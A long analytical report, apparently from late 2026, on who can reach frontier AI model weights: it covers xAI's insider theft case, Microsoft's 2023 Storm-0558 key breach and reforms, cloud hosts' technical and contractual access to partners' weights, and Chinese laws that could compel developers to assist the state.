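The August framework is harder to reconcile with the Li case. xAI published it on 20 August, nine days after finding the evidence against him, and said in it that the company had implemented standards sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. If xAI's allegations are true, Li was such an actor and had succeeded less than a month earlier. xAI may have tightened its controls in the meantime, or may not have counted source code as critical model information, but it did not explain.

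A week later, xAI gave the court more detail about its security than it had given the public. Its complaint mentions background checks for employees and contractors who may access xAI's data, training that ends with a test, encrypted laptops, NIST 800-171 and SOC 2. The last two did not appear in the company's framework until June 2026. xAI had a legal reason to describe its security, since US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. By its own account, xAI already had these controls when it says Li took the files.

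### Why these cases became public

Outsiders learned of the keys because two people posted them on a site that GitGuardian scans. A scanner would not have found a key that an employee sold privately. People noticed the prompt changes because Grok answers in public on X and because xAI, unusually, let people read its prompt. The same edit to a chatbot with a secret prompt and private conversations might have gone unnoticed for months. Li's case is public because xAI chose to sue rather than settle quietly.

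Musk's companies also attract more reporters than most. For all these reasons, the number of known incidents can't show that xAI's controls are worse than those of Meta, Amazon or DeepSeek. The details of each case are better evidence, because leaving a key active for two months after a warning is a failure whether or not other companies have done the same. But the keys and the prompt changes all date from before xAI's framework listed role-based access or real-time monitoring, so they are much weaker evidence about who can access its models at the end of 2026.

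## Microsoft's 2023 breach and what it says about Microsoft's access claims

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. A US government board investigated and published its findings, so outsiders know far more about Microsoft's worst recent breach than about the incidents at xAI. The board examined things that Microsoft's promises about model weights also depend on, such as how the company guards its most valuable secrets, what its logs record and whether it corrects its mistakes. However, the hackers came from outside the company, and the inquiry did not concern AI models.

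### How the stolen key worked

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that gives them access for a limited time. The service signs the token with a secret key to show that it is genuine. Anyone who has that key can make tokens for other people without knowing their passwords.

The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer services such as Outlook.com. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, also accepted it because the developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of account a key was for. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

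In May and June 2023 the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into selected mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals around the world. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state was due to visit Beijing.

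State Department analysts discovered the intrusion on 15 June, when they noticed odd access to mailboxes, and contacted Microsoft the next day. They had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", using a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not realise until 26 June that someone was making tokens with its key.

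### The errors the board called avoidable

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of officials and private experts, loosely modelled on the agency that investigates American plane crashes. It interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It blamed a series of errors, including these:

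- Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage. It had planned to retire the stolen key that March.
- It had no automatic alert to warn staff that a key was too old.
- Its systems accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued.
- In 2021 it let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its network without noticing that Storm-0558 had already compromised it.

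The Cyber Safety Review Board also compared Microsoft with its competitors. After a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system so that, where possible, it records each token it issues and can recognise a forged one. Amazon ties each signed request to a single action, so a thief can't reuse the request for another action. Microsoft had faced the same kind of attacker for years without making comparable changes. The board thought each of Microsoft's failings might be understandable alone, but that together they showed that the company had given security too low a priority.

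### How the hackers got the key

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider had stolen the key when Microsoft created it. The company found no evidence of a malicious insider and considers that explanation unlikely, but it has never established how or when the key left its systems.

In September 2023 Microsoft gave the public a much more confident account. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, that mistakenly included the key. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging, and Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that could reach it. Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to have a record of the theft, but it called this sequence of events the most probable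 explanation.

Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realised it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the board so in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. Microsoft argued that the errors were "not material", but the board disagreed because customers who thought the company had found and fixed the cause could not judge their own risk. In Lawfare's analysis, the missing evidence reduced the crash-dump theory from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key out and the hackers reached it through an engineer's account.

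The correction also changed how Microsoft described its internal rules. In September the company had called moving the crash dump "consistent with our standard debugging processes", although its policy was that keys should never leave the protected environment. In March it said instead that the old process had simply not prohibited such a move. An outsider reading the policy could not have known that engineers worked with this exception.

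### Midnight Blizzard

In January 2024, while the board was still working, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion. Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read highly sensitive corporate email. Microsoft said the hackers had started by guessing the password of an old test account. In March it said they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

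This second case was outside the Cyber Safety Review Board's remit, so there is no independent account of it, though the board was troubled that it happened only months after the first. It may be the more relevant of the two for access to AI models, since source code and internal systems are closer to model weights than customers' email is. Microsoft has not said that the group reached any weights.

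### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched its main reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024 in response to both intrusions. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) sets out six "pillars": identities and secrets, Microsoft's own cloud accounts and live systems, networks, engineering systems, threat detection, and threat response. Many of the goals, such as enforcing least privilege for 100% of users and applications, apply to every system. Microsoft said its goals matched all the board's recommendations to it and to cloud companies in general.

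In the memo *Prioritizing security above all else*, Satya Nadella told Microsoft employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security, though it is hard to tell how much this matters. Nadella's pay rose by about 22% to $96.5 million in 2025, Windows Central reported, and the pay committee mentioned security in its letter, but the coverage doesn't include how much of the award depended on security.

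The changes to signing keys are the most thorough. At the launch, Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, promised to replace keys automatically "with no potential for human access, whatsoever", according to SecurityWeek. Without that access, employees couldn't leak the keys. Microsoft planned to keep them in dedicated hardware and to use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor is working on it. By April 2025 it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts onto confidential computing machines, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft's framework for frontier models contains no comparable promise about model weights.

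The most recent figures are from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report published in July. The table also includes earlier figures on hardened workstations and unused accounts from THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025), and a figure on signing keys that Microsoft published in November 2025. A "tenant" is an organisation's own section of Microsoft's cloud, with its own users and permissions.

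| Measure | Progress | Use against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Signing for Entra ID, the login system for organisations, on confidential machines | About 95% (November 2025) | Keeps staff from reading or copying the keys |
| Hardened workstations for access to live systems | 98,000 devices (April 2025) | Makes it harder to run unapproved software or take data out |
| Removal of unused tenants | 6.3 million (April 2025) | Removes old accounts that people have forgotten |
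| Removal of unused applications | 1.4 million (July 2026) | Removes permissions that nobody needs |
| Login methods that resist phishing | 99.97% of pairs of users and devices (July 2026) | Stops outsiders from posing as staff, but not staff who misuse their own access |

Microsoft counted 28 objectives in April 2025. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says in its summary that three have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. If there are still 28, the summary leaves out ten.

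All these figures come from Microsoft. Its senior executives review progress every week and its board of directors every quarter, but its announcements name no outside verifier. The review board had recommended that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, check each year which security practices the big cloud companies had adopted and publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer. CISA is now in a poor position to do this. It has lost about 1,000 workers, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026), and has had no confirmed director since January 2025.

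Microsoft's claim to have improved has some outside support. Rob Joyce, a member of the review board and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, credited the company with "significant effort" to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). He knew the evidence well and had just signed a harsh report, so his praise is credible. But he wrote it in April 2024, before most of the reported progress.

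### What the breach implies for model weights

A copy of a signing key works as well as the original, and the same is true of a model's weights. But a signing key is so small that nobody would notice it leaving in ordinary traffic, and the limits on outbound data that can slow the theft of weights would not stop it. The consumer login system was also more than 20 years old, whereas the machines that train Microsoft's models are new and may have had better controls from the start.

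On the other hand, a delay in noticing the theft would do more harm with stolen weights than with the stolen key, because Microsoft could not revoke the weights as it could the key once it understood the problem.

Microsoft already had many of the standard insider controls in 2023. It listed background checks, dedicated accounts, secure workstations, hardware tokens and temporary permissions for staff who entered the environment where it kept its keys, and it has since described similar controls for its AI systems. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is right, the controls on entry worked, but someone following an accepted debugging routine moved the key out of that environment without knowing it. The same could happen to model weights, for example if a crashed server saved a copy of the memory holding a model, or if a researcher copied a checkpoint to a more convenient location.

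The breach also shows that restricting which teams can access the weights works only if the login system is secure. Hackers who can forge a token or take over an engineer's account get that engineer's permissions, and the access controls treat them as insiders. Giving fewer people access therefore also protects against outsiders, because there are fewer accounts they could use to reach the weights.

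#### Logs and public statements

Microsoft's promises about monitoring depend on records existing when someone needs them, and in 2023 they didn't. The company now aims to keep all security logs for at least two years. It believes that Storm-0558 was in its corporate network between April and August 2021, and it discovered the forged tokens in late June 2023, so logs kept for exactly two years would have covered only the later part of that 2021 period. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended recording all access to signing keys, checking the records continuously for misuse by insiders or outsiders, and keeping them for as long as each key is in use and at least two years afterwards. Microsoft has published no retention period for records of who accessed its model weights.

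Microsoft's late correction affects how far readers can trust its other statements. Microsoft sent the British government a description of its AI security in October 2023, while it still had a mistaken account of the breach on its website. Nothing in the board's findings suggests that the description was false. But Microsoft left a known error uncorrected for months when nobody outside the company could check it, and outsiders also can't check what it has written about access to weights.

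### Failures since the reforms began

Microsoft has had other serious security problems since 2024. In July 2025, hackers, including some linked to the Chinese state, broke into many organisations through flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing software, SharePoint. An early fix had proved incomplete. The attacks hit servers that customers ran themselves, so they show little about access inside Microsoft.

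That summer, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that more closely resembled the 2023 case. It would have let an attacker impersonate almost any user of Entra ID, including administrators, because an old part of the system did not properly check which organisation a token came from. The victim's logs would have shown little. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft responded much better than in 2023, but an outsider had again found a serious weakness in how it checked tokens.

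The same month, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" supervised the engineers, but often lacked the technical skill to tell whether their commands were harmful. Microsoft then said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. The escorts were nominally a second person checking sensitive access. A company could truthfully describe such a check in a safety framework, and readers couldn't tell from the description that the second person didn't understand the first person's commands.

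In November 2026 an Outlook outage lasted nearly a day. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem, and there is no public evidence of a breach. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) complained that no independent body existed to confirm or refute Microsoft's explanation.

### What became of the board

The board learned things about Microsoft that no safety framework would have revealed. It found that the company had stopped replacing its keys, that the records of the theft were missing, and that competitors had protections Microsoft lacked. It also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. The board had no power to demand documents or testimony, so it relied on Microsoft's voluntary cooperation.

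In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the board and of every other advisory committee in the Department of Homeland Security. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, at the time. The department said it was ending the "misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that the department's new leaders should be free to appoint other members or find a better way to examine intrusions. In May 2025 four senators asked the department to re-establish the board, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). The board had still not returned by late November 2026.

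The executive order that created the board remained in force in September 2025, so the president could revive it by appointing new members. Jeff Greene, who helped design the board and later served on it, wants it to have a limited power to compel cooperation, because other companies may be less forthcoming than Microsoft (Greene (2025), in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). A developer whose staff member had stolen a model's weights would have strong commercial reasons to refuse a voluntary inquiry.

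## Can cloud hosts reach their partners' model weights?

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers rent many of the machines that run their models, and the weights must be on those machines for the models to run. A host's engineers may therefore be able to reach the weights without working for the developer. The hosts have built technical barriers to prevent this. Amazon has described its barriers in some detail, but its promises are mostly about customers' data rather than model weights.

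### Who runs whose models

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for years. In October 2025, it committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2025). An amended agreement in April 2026 kept Microsoft as the primary cloud partner but let OpenAI serve all its products through any provider. OpenAI had already made a deal to run services on Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). That February, it had also chosen Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to distribute its platform for AI agents, and planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips.

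Anthropic has spread its models at least as widely. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it never uses the computing power. Anthropic also buys computing power from SpaceX, which owns its rival SpaceXAI.

Outsiders can't compile a full list of hosts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that the prospectus never names Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Some suppliers may not hold weights, but each one that runs a closed model adds staff who might be able to reach its weights.

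Several hosts also compete with the developers they serve and own shares in them. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%. A host with such a stake would lose money if its partner's weights leaked, but it might still learn something useful for its own models by studying those weights.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

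Microsoft has a contractual right to OpenAI's models as well as physical control of some of the machines. Under the October 2025 agreement, its intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. According to Microsoft's announcement, the company keeps its rights to model weights, the code that runs the models and the code for fine-tuning them.

The agreement separately gave Microsoft rights to "research IP", which includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research. These rights would last through 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first.

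A licence to use a model doesn't necessarily include the right to a copy of it, and the announcement doesn't say whether Microsoft keeps its own copies of OpenAI's weights. But the two companies clearly expected Microsoft's researchers to build on OpenAI's technology, because they agreed limits on computing power in case Microsoft used that technology to develop general intelligence first.

Microsoft (2026) announced amended terms in April, under which the licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention weights, research or internal models, so it is unclear whether the earlier provisions on them still apply.

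This right matters for insider access because technical barriers in a data centre keep out only people without permission. A Microsoft researcher working with an OpenAI model under the licence has permission, so the relevant controls are Microsoft's rules for its own staff. Microsoft's safety framework does not cover other developers' unaltered models.

### Four places where the weights sit

The weights begin in storage as very large files. Hosts normally encrypt such files, so an engineer who copied them or took a disk could not use them without the key. However, customers can leave encryption off for some storage on Amazon's cloud.

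A separate key service stores the keys in tamper-resistant hardware. Amazon says it has removed all human access to the machines that run its key service. This makes it very hard for an employee to steal a key, but an intruder may not need to, because the service will decrypt a file for any person or program that the key's owner has authorised. It therefore matters a great deal whether the developer or the host owns the key.

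To run the model, a server decrypts the weights into its memory. On a conventional cloud server, a program called a hypervisor divides the machine among several customers and can read the memory of all of them. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can usually read that memory too, so encrypting the weights in storage does not protect them while the model is running.

Finally, the server loads the weights onto accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. The weights stay there while the model runs. Software on the server manages the accelerators and can ordinarily read their memory. A frontier model needs many accelerators, and the weights may also travel over the links between them, especially during training.

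Someone with physical access could attack at any of these points, for instance by attaching equipment to a server's memory. Amazon gives the people who build and operate its data centres no access to the software that runs there. Under this separation, a technician could open a server but not log in to it, and the software engineers who administer it would have no physical access.

### How Amazon's Nitro system keeps operators out

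Amazon has used a design called Nitro for all new types of cloud server since early 2018. Nitro moves most of the hypervisor's work onto separate cards that Amazon designs, and a security chip checks the server's basic software when the server starts. The small remaining hypervisor mainly keeps customers separate from one another.

Amazon says its Nitro servers have "zero operator access", meaning that nobody, including staff with the highest privileges, can log in to a server or read the memory a customer is using on it. To maintain a server, operators can only send it commands from a fixed list. The system checks and logs each command, and none of them returns customer data.

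Nitro's design is stronger than a rule against looking, because an engineer could break such a rule and hope that nobody reads the logs. Nitro is supposed to give engineers no command that would let them look. It also has no emergency procedure for switching off the protections, although Amazon allows emergency access to some of its other services, with prior checks, logs and alarms.

#### What NCC Group reviewed

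Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine the design in late 2022 and early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven of Amazon's claims in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC Group's report, and concluded that the design supported all of them. They found that operators could interact with a server only through the fixed commands. Permissions expired quickly, and quotas limited how many machines one person could affect in a given period. They also concluded that neither an operator nor a Nitro developer could slip unauthorised functions into the software.

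The review is useful evidence, because experienced outsiders questioned the system's lead engineer and read internal documents. But they did not test anything themselves. They relied on interviews, screen sharing and papers that Amazon let them read without making copies, and they could not confirm that Amazon had built the system as designed. Their review also left out several important parts:

- the hypervisor's own code;
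- the Nitro cards and the software on them;
- the physical security of the data centres.

Redford and Kuan gave no assurance about later technical changes or about departures from policy, whether "chosen or compelled" (in English translation). "Compelled" would cover a government order that forced Amazon to change the system. Their work is more than three years old, so it predates most of the servers that run today's models.

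One of their arguments is weaker for model weights than for ordinary data. They reasoned that Amazon's employees have no motive to access customers' data, because doing so would harm the company's business. That is plausible for a retailer's sales records, but a leading model's weights are valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to bribe or threaten an engineer. Amazon also trains competing models.

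### What Amazon promises about weights in Bedrock

Amazon's Bedrock service offers customers models from many developers, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. In February 2026 it added open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). All of these models, including Claude and GPT, now run on a system called Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

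When Anthropic rents servers directly from Amazon, Nitro is meant to protect Anthropic's data from Amazon's operators. In Bedrock, the models run in an account that belongs to Amazon's Bedrock service and that the model developers cannot access. Nitro still blocks the people who maintain the servers, but some other control has to stop the Bedrock team from copying the weights.

Mantle seems to provide part of that control. Its lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, described it in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025). Amazon left out the usual remote login tools, so no operator can sign in to the machines. Software updates need a valid signature to run. The services that handle model weights also produce an attestation, a signed record of the software a machine has started, so another system can detect an altered version.

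If Mantle works as Liguori described, an Amazon engineer could not log in to a running server and copy Claude. But he explicitly promised only that no operator can access "customer data", and his examples are users' prompts and the answers they receive. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, went a little further in mid-2026. She wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle had launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but gave no details of that protection.

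Neither post explains how the weights get from a developer into Mantle, who controls the keys that decrypt them, or how many people must approve a software update. The number of approvers matters because a signature shows only that an update went through the approval process. If one person could get an update signed, that person could approve a version that exports the weights. Amazon's general two-person rule for code should make this harder.

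The attestation would be most useful if developers could check it themselves and withhold their keys from an altered machine. Liguori doesn't say whether they can, and he cites no outside review of Mantle. NCC Group's second published review for Amazon covered a different service, which manages software containers.

Open-weight models still need protection from tampering. DeepSeek's weights are public, so nobody has to steal them from Amazon, but an insider there could replace them with an altered copy, and customers would probably blame DeepSeek for the results. Liguori mentions signatures on the software that runs the models but not on the weights. Anthropic's prototype for checking whether outputs come from a specific set of weights might detect such a swap.

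The terms of a hosting service can also change. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that Amazon weakened the separation between customers and model developers when it launched Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in June 2026. The complaint was about customers' data rather than model weights, but it illustrates why older descriptions of Bedrock may no longer be accurate.

### Azure and confidential computing

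Microsoft's closest equivalent is a range of "confidential" virtual machines on Azure. Their AMD or Intel processors encrypt memory with keys that the hypervisor cannot read. Attestation proves what software the machine is running, and a key service can withhold the key for the weights unless that proof is correct. RAND recommended this kind of technology for model weights in 2024.

Nitro's users rely on Amazon, which designed the barrier and also employs the people it is meant to keep out. Users of Azure's confidential machines rely more on the chip makers, so a Microsoft administrator would have to get past another company's hardware protections.

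Accelerators gained confidential modes later. Nvidia's H100 was the first widely sold AI chip with one, which encrypts data on its way to the chip and prevents the server from reading the chip's memory. Azure made machines with this mode generally available in 2024, each with one H100 and 94 gigabytes of accelerator memory. A model with a terabyte of weights would need more than ten times that much memory. The H100 doesn't encrypt the direct links between chips, though Nvidia's next generation does. Azure offers these machines, but that doesn't establish that Microsoft runs OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on them.

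Confidential computing has known weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly inferred secrets from a processor's timing and other side effects, and have found flaws in the software built into the chips. In 2025 academic teams also defeated the protections of leading Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. Chip makers generally don't promise to resist such physical attacks. This is a serious limitation when the potential attacker is the cloud host, because the host owns the building and employs the technicians.

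Azure also offers Customer Lockbox, which lets a customer approve or refuse a Microsoft engineer's request to access the customer's data during a support case. A developer could use it as a second approval from outside the host. It does not apply to some emergencies or to legal demands for data.

### The digital escorts

ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China and elsewhere to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud for nearly a decade, without the department realizing it. The department's rules required people who handled sensitive data to be citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft had "digital escorts" with security clearances enter commands for these engineers, because hiring Americans to do all the maintenance would have cost more.

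An engineer in China would open a support ticket and meet an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor had about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of these sessions a month, and it advertised the escort job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a security clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

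Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". This may have been literally true, since the escorts did the typing, but engineers in China were deciding which commands ran on the Pentagon's servers. The company also cited the escorts' training and an internal review of requests. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice-president who helped develop the arrangement, said audit logs could alert the company or the government to problems. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers abused the arrangement.

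Microsoft said it had told the government about escorts. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. In it, Microsoft wrote that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel", but did not mention that those personnel could be foreigners working abroad. An outside assessor had reviewed the company's controls, but Microsoft chose and paid that assessor, as the government's process requires. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed the lapse on officials not asking "the perfect question".

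Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. ProPublica reported that the department still sent the company a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether the engineers had compromised national security. In September 2025 the department banned cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

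The escorts worked on government systems, and Azure's AI machines may have quite different controls, so the case doesn't show that Microsoft's engineers can reach OpenAI's weights. But the Defense Department misunderstood who was maintaining its systems, even though it is a powerful customer with its own security agency and a right to see confidential plans. An AI developer with good engineers might ask better questions, but the public can't ask them and sees much less than the department did.

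### Whose disclosure covers the host's staff?

A cloud host's engineer with access to a partner's weights could be covered by neither company's safety policy. Amazon's framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon", so its capability thresholds and promises of extra security don't cover Claude, even when it runs on Amazon's machines. However, the framework's appendix on general security describes protections that benefit every Amazon customer, including AI developers.

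California's act puts the duty on the developer. Its clause on unreleased weights covers "internal or external parties", so it must also cover a host's engineers. But the act does not require the developer to name its hosts or publish its agreements with them.

Anthropic has done more. Its 2025 security text requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls. This requirement depends on Anthropic's contracts with those partners, because Anthropic cannot discipline a Google or Amazon employee.

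Those contracts are mostly not public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits Anthropic attached to its October 2026 registration statement. It lists financing agreements with Amazon and Google, a chip lease and two office leases, but no cloud hosting agreement. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed. OpenAI has made no such filing.

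One publicly known contractual remedy lets Anthropic end its deals with Google, Amazon or Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to correct it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The relevant wording isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether an engineer's unauthorised look at the weights would count as a material breach. Ending the contract also wouldn't retrieve a stolen copy of the weights.

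| Text | What it tells readers about a host's staff | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's framework and posts on Mantle | Operators cannot log in to Nitro or Mantle machines | Who controls the keys and copies of partners' weights |
| Microsoft's announcements about OpenAI | Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 | Which employees may use the models or hold the weights |
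| Anthropic's 2025 security text | Hosting partners must have equivalent controls | How each host meets that requirement |
| Anthropic's filed contracts, as Rijo lists them | How some hosts and suppliers finance Anthropic | The hosting terms, including any rules on access |

None of these texts gives the number of people at a host who could obtain a partner's weights. They also don't establish whether the developer must approve such access or whether the host must tell the developer when it happens.

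## State access to models at Chinese developers

A government can order people who already have access to a model to use that access on its behalf, without planting an insider or breaking in. Chinese law gives officials several ways to do this, and the Communist Party has others that depend less on law. There is no public record of Chinese officials taking a closed model's weights. The documented cases mostly concern state control over developers' staff, investors and releases.

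### What the security laws require

Three laws oblige companies to help the police and the security agencies:

| Law | What it requires | Stated limits and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017), Articles 7 and 14 | Organisations and citizens must support intelligence work, and agencies may demand that support | The work must follow the law; up to 15 days' detention for obstructing it |
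| National Intelligence Law, Articles 16 and 17 | Officials may question people, examine their files, and take over communications equipment and buildings | Officials must follow state regulations |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 35 | Organisations must cooperate when the police or state security need data | Only for national security or criminal investigations, after "strict approval procedures"; fines of up to 500,000 yuan for a company that refuses |
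| Cybersecurity Law (2017), originally Article 28 | Network operators must give the police and state security technical support | Only for national security or criminal investigations |

None of these articles mentions AI models. But the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, which would include a file of model weights. "Technical support" could also cover helping officials run or alter a model, since the Cybersecurity Law doesn't define the term.

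The approval procedures offer some protection. When the Data Security Law was still a draft, DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that the procedures might be a step towards limiting the broad Intelligence Law. But the provision doesn't require a court's approval or give the company a way to check that the agency followed the procedures.

### The dispute over Article 7

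Under Article 7 of China's Intelligence Law, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Many Western officials and analysts read this as a general duty to hand over whatever an intelligence agency asks for.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argued that China's National Intelligence Law moved people's duties from defence to offence, because it required citizens and companies to help Chinese agencies gather intelligence, whereas an earlier law had required them to help stop foreign spies. The law contains no explicit right to refuse and doesn't define "intelligence" or "obstruct", so an agency might treat a simple refusal as obstruction. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* adds that the duty applies to Chinese citizens and companies wherever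 they are. NCSC (2023), the US government's counter-intelligence centre, warned more cautiously that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist.

Some legal scholars read the article more narrowly. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center argued in 2024 that it may never have been meant to make people gather or share information. He noted that the law punishes obstruction but not failure to help, and that the words "according to law" bring in the limits of other statutes. Article 11 directs agencies to collect intelligence on threats with a foreign connection. On this reading, an agency could ask a developer for a suspected foreign spy's chatbot conversations, but it would have a much weaker claim to the weights of an unreleased model that the army wanted for its own use.

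The law's drafting history supports both readings. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner took this as a sign that the drafters had to soften the law. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the law, thinks they chose the general word so that it would cover every kind of organisation.

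The law clearly applies to a developer whose researchers and servers are in China, so its reach abroad, which Huawei's critics and defenders argued about for years, matters less for such a developer. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and staff abroad. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned Zhong Lun's independence because its managing partner was also a deputy party secretary. The law firm Mannheimer Swartling (2019) concluded that the law could apply to Chinese groups' foreign subsidiaries, although it worked from an English translation. According to the Financial Times, China's vice-minister of foreign affairs said that organisations and citizens had to assist intelligence work, but that China asked its companies to obey local laws abroad.

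The two sides disagree less about what would happen in practice. Daum accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from a security agency. Carlsson agrees, and attributes this to power relations and custom rather than statute. Officials can also act outside the law. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* gives the example of Hong Kong booksellers whom the authorities took to the mainland without legal process.

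No known case tests either reading of Article 7 on an AI model. The lack of cases is weak evidence of restraint, because Article 7 also requires people to keep secret any intelligence work they know about. But Chinese officials have gained a good deal of control over AI companies without publicly relying on Article 7, which fits Carlsson's account better than either reading.

### Registration, testing and export approval

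China's regulators have a more routine means of access. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must register its algorithm and undergo a security assessment. Article 19 requires the company to cooperate with inspections, explain its training data and algorithms, and provide "necessary" technical and data support. Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential.

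The rules don't require a company to hand over its weights, although a regulator could argue that an inspection requires it. They also don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so regulators normally wouldn't inspect a model that only staff use.

Employees of Chinese AI companies anonymously described the testing to the Financial Times in 2024. They said that officials ask a model large numbers of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, and one described an audit in the company's conference room. Officials can do this with a working copy of the service, as any customer could, and don't need the weights.

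The same rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the state openly influences what models tell people. This makes secret interference harder to recognise. An engineer told to change how a model discusses a politician may have no way to tell whether the instruction enforces the censorship rules or serves an official's private purpose.

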